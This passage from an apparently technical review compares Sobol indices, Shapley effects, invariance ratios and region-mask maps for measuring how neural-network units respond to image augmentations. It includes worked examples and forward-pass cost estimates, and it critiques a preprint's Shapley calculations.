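| Blur, then grayscale | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| Average (Shapley effect) | 0.864 | 0.136 |

For d variables, the formula is

Shᵢ = (1/d) × Σ [c(u with i) − c(u)] / (number of sets of the same size as u)

where c is the closed index and the sum runs over every set u of the other variables, including the empty set. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, list three conditions that only this rule satisfies. The shares must add up to the value of the full set. Two variables that add the same amount to every set must get equal shares. If the value is the sum of two separate values, the shares must be the sums of the separate shares.

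When the inputs are independent, an input's Shapley effect is its first-order index plus its share of every interaction it takes part in, with each interaction split equally among the inputs involved. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) shows this for three inputs, where the effect of the first is Sh₁ = S₁ + S₁₂/2 + S₁₃/2 + S₁₂₃/3. A Shapley effect therefore lies between the first-order and total indices.

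Shapley effects divide the variance from interactions among the variables, so they don't show how much of a variable's effect comes from interactions. Suppose grayscale and blur each lower a unit's activation by 2, whatever the other does. Both have a first-order index of 0.5 and a Shapley effect of 0.5. Suppose a second unit responds only when exactly one of the two is on. Its first-order indices are 0 because all its variance comes from the interaction, but its Shapley effects are also 0.5 and 0.5. Anyone looking for units that specialise in colour would want to tell these two units apart. Borgonovo and colleagues describe an extension, Shapley-Owen values, that also measures joint contributions, but it loses the convenience of one number per variable.

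### The cost of Shapley effects

For AlexNet and the first set of augmentations, the preprint used 3,932,160 forward passes for the Shapley effects and 2,359,296 for the Sobol indices. The Shapley count is the product of 256 random orders, 15 variables, 64 settings of the variables held fixed, and 16 images for each setting. The preprint used fewer settings or images for VGG11 and ResNet18, so their Shapley effects took about 17 per cent fewer passes than their Sobol indices.

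These counts don't show which estimates are more precise. If the amount a variable adds has a standard deviation of 0.2 across orders, the average over 256 orders has a standard error of 0.0125, even if each amount is exact.

For independent inputs, a more economical method exists. Hirono and Goda (2026), in *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs*, describe it as the starting point for their own work:

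1. Draw two complete recipes for an image, A and B, and a random order of the variables.
2. Run the network on the A image.
3. Replace the variables of A with those of B one at a time, in that order, and run the network after each replacement.
4. After each run, calculate half the squared difference from the activation for the A image. Credit the change in this number to the variable just replaced.

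Suppose A is the unaltered photograph, which gives the toy unit an activation of 10, and B is the grey and blurred version, which gives 6. If grayscale is applied first, the activations are 10, 6 and 6, and half their squared differences from A's activation are 0, 8 and 8, so grayscale gets 8 and blur gets 0. If blur is applied first, the activations are 10, 8 and 6, so blur gets 2 and grayscale gets 6. Averaging over all pairs of recipes and both orders gives 2.375 for grayscale and 0.375 for blur, which are 0.864 and 0.136 of the variance.

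With eight variables, each order takes nine passes. The number of passes the preprint uses for the Sobol indices would therefore be enough for 262,144 orders instead of 256, each with fresh recipes.

An experimenter who already has first-order, second-order and total indices can bound the Shapley effects without any new passes. Suppose one of eight variables has a first-order index of 0.05, second-order indices that add up to 0.20, and a total index of 0.40. Interactions among three or more variables account for the remaining 0.15. The variable's Shapley effect includes its first-order index, half of its second-order indices, and between an eighth and a third of the remaining 0.15, so it lies between 0.169 and 0.200.

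### Why the number of parameters matters

The preprint's Sobol analysis of the first set has eight variables, but its Shapley calculation has 15, which equals the set's seven numerical parameters, five on/off switches and three other variables combined. Counting the second set the same way gives 20, which also matches the Shapley calculation. The calculation therefore seems to have treated each of these inputs as a separate player and combined the results by augmentation afterwards.

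An augmentation's total Shapley effect can depend on whether its parameters are treated as separate players or as one. Suppose all of a unit's variance comes from a three-way interaction between class and the horizontal and vertical positions of the erased rectangle. If all three are separate players, each gets a third, so erasing gets two thirds. If the two positions form one player, erasing and class get half each. An augmentation with more parameters can therefore receive more credit for the same behaviour when its parameters are counted separately.

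The preprint's lists of the most sensitive classes fit this explanation. The table shows the highest Shapley effect among ResNet18's 1,000 final outputs for some of the augmentations, and the number of separate players for each.

| Augmentation | Separate players | Highest Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|
| Local blur | 6 | 0.55 |
| Erasing | 5 | 0.49 |
| Rolling | 3 | 0.50 |
| Brightness | 2 | 0.49 |
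| Rotation | 2 | 0.36 |
| Sharpening | 1 | 0.32 |
| Horizontal flip | 1 | 0.25 |

Local blur ranks first, although it lowers ResNet18's accuracy by only about one percentage point. Sharpening and the flip also barely affect accuracy, but they rank last. Seven augmentations are too few to draw a firm conclusion, and the highest of 1,000 estimates is always partly noise. Repeating the calculation with one player per augmentation would be a direct test.

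If every pass used a new photograph, the distortion would grow. The variance due to the photograph would be attributed to whichever player came first in each order, so on average all 15 players would get equal shares. Erasing, with five players, would get five fifteenths of this variance, and sharpening, with one, would get one fifteenth.

The Shapley lists also contain different classes from the first-order lists. For erasing in AlexNet, the first-order list includes "screen", "television" and "monitor", while the Shapley list includes "rock python", "magnetic compass" and "paperknife". Kharyuk and colleagues find the Shapley list hard to interpret because most of these objects lack a filled rectangle. A class can enter the Shapley list through interactions alone, so it doesn't have to visibly resemble the augmentation.

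### Do on/off switches rule out Sobol indices?

Kharyuk and colleagues turned to Shapley effects because they wanted to give every augmentation an on/off switch. They argue that an augmentation's parameters then depend on its switch. When blur is off, for example, its strength takes a fixed value that leaves the image unchanged. They conclude that a variance decomposition that assumes independent inputs becomes unreliable, whereas Shapley effects allow for dependence.

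Under the preprint's definition, the dependence exists only within each augmentation. Equation 11 gives the probability of a complete recipe as a product, with one factor for each augmentation and one each for class, partition and order. Whether blur is on is therefore independent of the settings for erasing. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, write that Sobol indices require independence between inputs "or subsets of inputs". Grouping each augmentation's switch with its parameters meets that requirement, and the preprint already merges them this way when it reports its results.

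Even the dependence within an augmentation comes from how its settings are recorded. Suppose blur is off in half of the runs, weak in a quarter and strong in a quarter. A unit's activation is 10 without blur, 8 with weak blur and 4 with strong blur, so its mean is 8 and its variance is 6.

If an experimenter draws a blur strength in every run and ignores it when the blur switch is off, the switch and the strength are independent. The switch then has a first-order index of 0.667, the strength has 0.167, and their interaction has 0.167. If the experimenter instead records the strength as zero whenever blur is off, the strength alone determines the activation and explains all the variance. The switch still explains 0.667 of the variance by itself, so the two shares add up to 1.667. In both cases, the images and activations are the same, and blur as a whole has an index of 1.

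Ordinary Sobol indices therefore remain valid with switches. In SALib, the experimenter adds each switch to its augmentation's group, which doesn't increase the number of forward passes.

Using the switches for both methods would also make the results easier to compare, because any difference would come from the measure rather than the images.

### When augmentations really depend on each other

Some sensible designs create dependence between augmentations. An experimenter might limit each photograph to two alterations to keep it recognisable, so if blur and erasing are on, grayscale must be off. Another might blur the darkest photographs most, to imitate a camera in dim light. A third design draws an overall severity for each photograph, then chooses each augmentation's strength to suit it.

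Sobol indices are hard to interpret in such cases. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) explains that the decomposition into parts is no longer unique, so one can still estimate the indices but can't read them as percentages of variance. The total index can even miss an important variable. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) gives an example in which two perfectly correlated inputs both have a total index of 0, because fixing one also fixes the other and no variance remains.

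Shapley effects stay between 0 and 1 and still add up to 1, but they can give credit to a variable that does not affect the unit. Suppose a unit responds only to brightness, and the experimenter always sets the blur to match the brightness. Either variable alone predicts the activation perfectly, so each gets a Shapley effect of 0.5, even though the unit does not respond to blur. As Hirono and Goda put it, Shapley effects allocate the combined contributions of interactions and dependence rather than separating them.

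*Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) proposes another way to divide the variance among dependent inputs. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) compares Shapley effects with pairs of Sobol indices. In each pair, one index includes what a variable shares with the others through dependence, and the other excludes it. A large gap between blur's two Sobol indices would show that much of its apparent effect comes from its link with brightness.

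Shapley effects are also harder to estimate. Calculating one may require fixing the blur and redrawing the severity that led to it, reversing the order in which the experimenter generated them. Hirono and Goda sample this way with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which approaches the required distribution through a series of random changes. They run pairs of linked chains and use the differences between them to remove the error from stopping after a finite number of steps.

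In an image study, the experimenter writes the sampling program and can often take a simpler approach by choosing independent input variables. For example, if blur strength depends on an overall severity and a separate random adjustment that are independent of each other, these two can be the inputs, and ordinary Sobol indices apply. The index for severity measures the effect of making all the alterations stronger together, and the index for the adjustment measures the effect of changes in blur beyond those caused by severity.

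### Altering one thing at a time

Changing only one property of an unaltered photograph misses combined effects, but unlike a Sobol analysis, it shows whether the activation rises or falls. It also measures the unit's response to an otherwise ordinary photograph instead of a heavily distorted one.

The preprint's appendix lists forward passes for the rank-biserial correlation, a measure of this type. To compare blurred with unblurred photographs, one takes every pair containing one of each. The correlation is the fraction of pairs in which the blurred photograph gives the higher activation, minus the fraction in which it gives the lower. If these fractions are 0.8 and 0.2, the correlation is 0.6. A value of −0.6 would mean that blur usually lowers the activation.

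The number of passes depends on how many photographs the experimenter uses. In the appendix's count, each photograph has 94 versions: the original, one for each of three augmentations without parameters, and ten for each of nine augmentations with parameters. One photograph therefore takes 94 passes, and 50 photographs from each of 1,000 classes take 4.7 million, not far below the 5.2 million for AlexNet's two Sobol analyses.

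A few tests of combined augmentations can check for interactions, the main thing that testing each augmentation alone misses. The 12 augmentations form 66 pairs. If applying both augmentations in a pair changes the activation by about the sum of their separate changes, the two interact little at those settings.

### Measuring invariance with a ratio of variances

A unit is invariant to blur if blurring a photograph leaves its activation unchanged. One way to measure this is to run many photographs at many blur strengths and calculate two variances:

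- the variance across blur strengths for a fixed photograph, averaged over photographs
- the variance across photographs for a fixed blur strength, averaged over strengths

The variance that blur causes in a unit's activation, divided by the variance caused by changing the photograph, is 0 if the unit is completely invariant to blur. A ratio of 0.05 means blur causes a twentieth as much variance. With 1,000 photographs and 20 blur strengths, computing this ratio for every unit in the network takes 20,000 forward passes.

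If blur and the photograph are the only inputs, this ratio equals blur's total Sobol index divided by the photograph's, because the first variance is the numerator of blur's index and the second is the numerator of the photograph's.

The ratio of a unit's variance across colour settings for each photograph to its variance across photographs for each colour setting can detect effects that cancel in a pooled first-order index. For example, if a unit's activation falls from 6 to 4 when frog photographs turn grey and rises from 4 to 6 when television photographs do, the changes cancel and grayscale has a first-order index of 0. But both variances are 1, so the ratio is 1, which correctly shows that the unit is far from invariant.

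A low ratio can be misleading, because adding more varied photographs raises the second variance and lowers the ratio even if blur has the same effect as before. The measure also tests one augmentation at a time, so it can miss that a unit is invariant to blur in colour photographs but not in grey ones.

### Sobol indices for regions of a photograph

None of these measures shows which part of a photograph a unit responds to. Fel and colleagues address that question with random masks. Each mask is a grid of 11 by 11 cells, and each cell is an input variable with a value between 0 and 1. A value of 1 leaves the cell's pixels unchanged, 0 turns them black, and values in between darken them partly. The output is the network's score for the class of interest.

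The 121 variables are independent, so the usual A and B tables work. Fel and colleagues used 32 rows and estimated the total indices with Jansen's estimator, which takes 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 passes for each photograph. With so few rows, each index is typically wrong by about a quarter of its value or more, but a map of the important regions depends mainly on their ranking.

To test the maps, they deleted pixels in order of importance and measured how quickly the class score fell. A faster fall gives a lower deletion score, which is better. On ResNet50V2, maps made from total indices scored 0.121, while RISE, which also uses random masks, scored 0.127 with about 8,000 passes. Maps made from first-order indices scored 0.170, which suggests that much of the useful information came from interactions between regions. On the other three networks tested, a method that uses the network's internal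 gradients did better than the Sobol maps.

Altering too much of an input at once can make Sobol indices worse explanations. Fel and colleagues deleted random sets of words to explain how BERT, a language model, classified film reviews. Removing one word at a time gave better explanations, with a deletion score of 0.531 against 0.662 for the total Sobol indices (lower is better). The Sobol masks had removed about half of the words on average, and when Fel and colleagues removed far fewer, the score improved to 0.527. Stacking seven augmentations on a photograph creates a similar problem.

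Region maps can complement an analysis of augmentations. If a unit has a high index for erasing, region maps for a few photographs could show whether the unit depends on the frog's head or on the background. Variance has no sign, so Fel and colleagues also offer a version that blacks out each region separately and uses the direction of the change as the sign of that region's index.

### Cheaper analyses of expensive networks

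Kharyuk and colleagues suggest that analysing separate segments of a network might help with large models that take a lot of computation to run. Their segment experiment, which used one hue, saturation or value channel at a time, had N = 2¹³ (8,192) rows. This gives 147,456 passes for the first set of augmentations, a sixteenth of the number for the intact networks.

The saving comes from the smaller N, which would reduce the number of passes through an intact network just as much. Isolating a segment may increase the computation. In the intact ResNet18, the third block of layers receives maps of 28 by 28 locations. The activation counts in the preprint's appendix imply that the isolated block received the full 224 by 224 photograph, which has 64 times as many locations. One pass through that block then takes about 14 times as many multiplications as an ordinary pass through the whole network.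 Shrinking the photograph to 28 by 28 would avoid this.

The results don't support using segments as a substitute either, since a segment matched its own checkpoint no better than it matched others. The value channel gave the closest match and saturation the weakest, perhaps because value looks most like an ordinary photograph. Converting an image to grayscale also sets saturation to zero everywhere, so the segment receives a blank image. Kharyuk and colleagues conclude that sensitivity depends on both the input data and the earlier layers, which is a good reason to keep the earlier layers in place.

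Running the intact network on the same 8,192 rows gives results for every checkpoint at once. Leaving out second-order indices reduces the passes from 147,456 to 81,920. For a total index of 0.5, the standard error of a first-order index is about 0.011, which is small enough to detect strong effects but too large to rank indices of 0.01 or 0.02.

An emulator can reduce the number of runs further. It is a statistical model fitted to a limited number of runs and then used in place of the original model. Francom and Nachtsheim tested one on a model of material strength with ten inputs. With 1,000 runs, the emulator produced nearly the same first-order and total indices as two million runs of the model itself. With tens of thousands of runs, however, a direct method became more accurate than the emulator.

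Emulators work best with a few numerical inputs and few outputs. They could suit a single photograph with varying blur, brightness and rotation, as in the polynomial that Bahr and colleagues fitted. They are less suitable for the preprint's full design, because the class input has 1,000 unordered values and AlexNet's 205,672 activations would each need a fitted model unless the outputs were compressed.

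### Matching the measure to the question

In the table, N is the number of rows in table A and d is the number of variables or groups.

| Question | Measure | Forward passes | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does blur raise or lower the activation for an ordinary photograph? | One alteration at a time | One per setting, plus one for the original | Combined effects |
| Does blur matter less to the unit than a change of photograph? | Invariance ratio | Photographs × settings | Other alterations |
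| Which units respond to the loss of colour in a consistent direction? | First-order index | N(d + 2) | Effects that depend on the photograph or other alterations |
| Which variables can the experimenter leave out? | Total index | N(d + 2) | Which variables interact |
| Do grayscale and class interact? | Second-order index | N(2d + 2) | Interactions among three or more variables |
| How can each variable get one share of the variance? | Shapley effect | d + 1 per random order, for independent inputs | Separate effects versus interactions |
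| Which part of this photograph matters? | Total index for regions | 3,936 per photograph with an 11 by 11 grid and N = 32 | The kind of alteration that matters |
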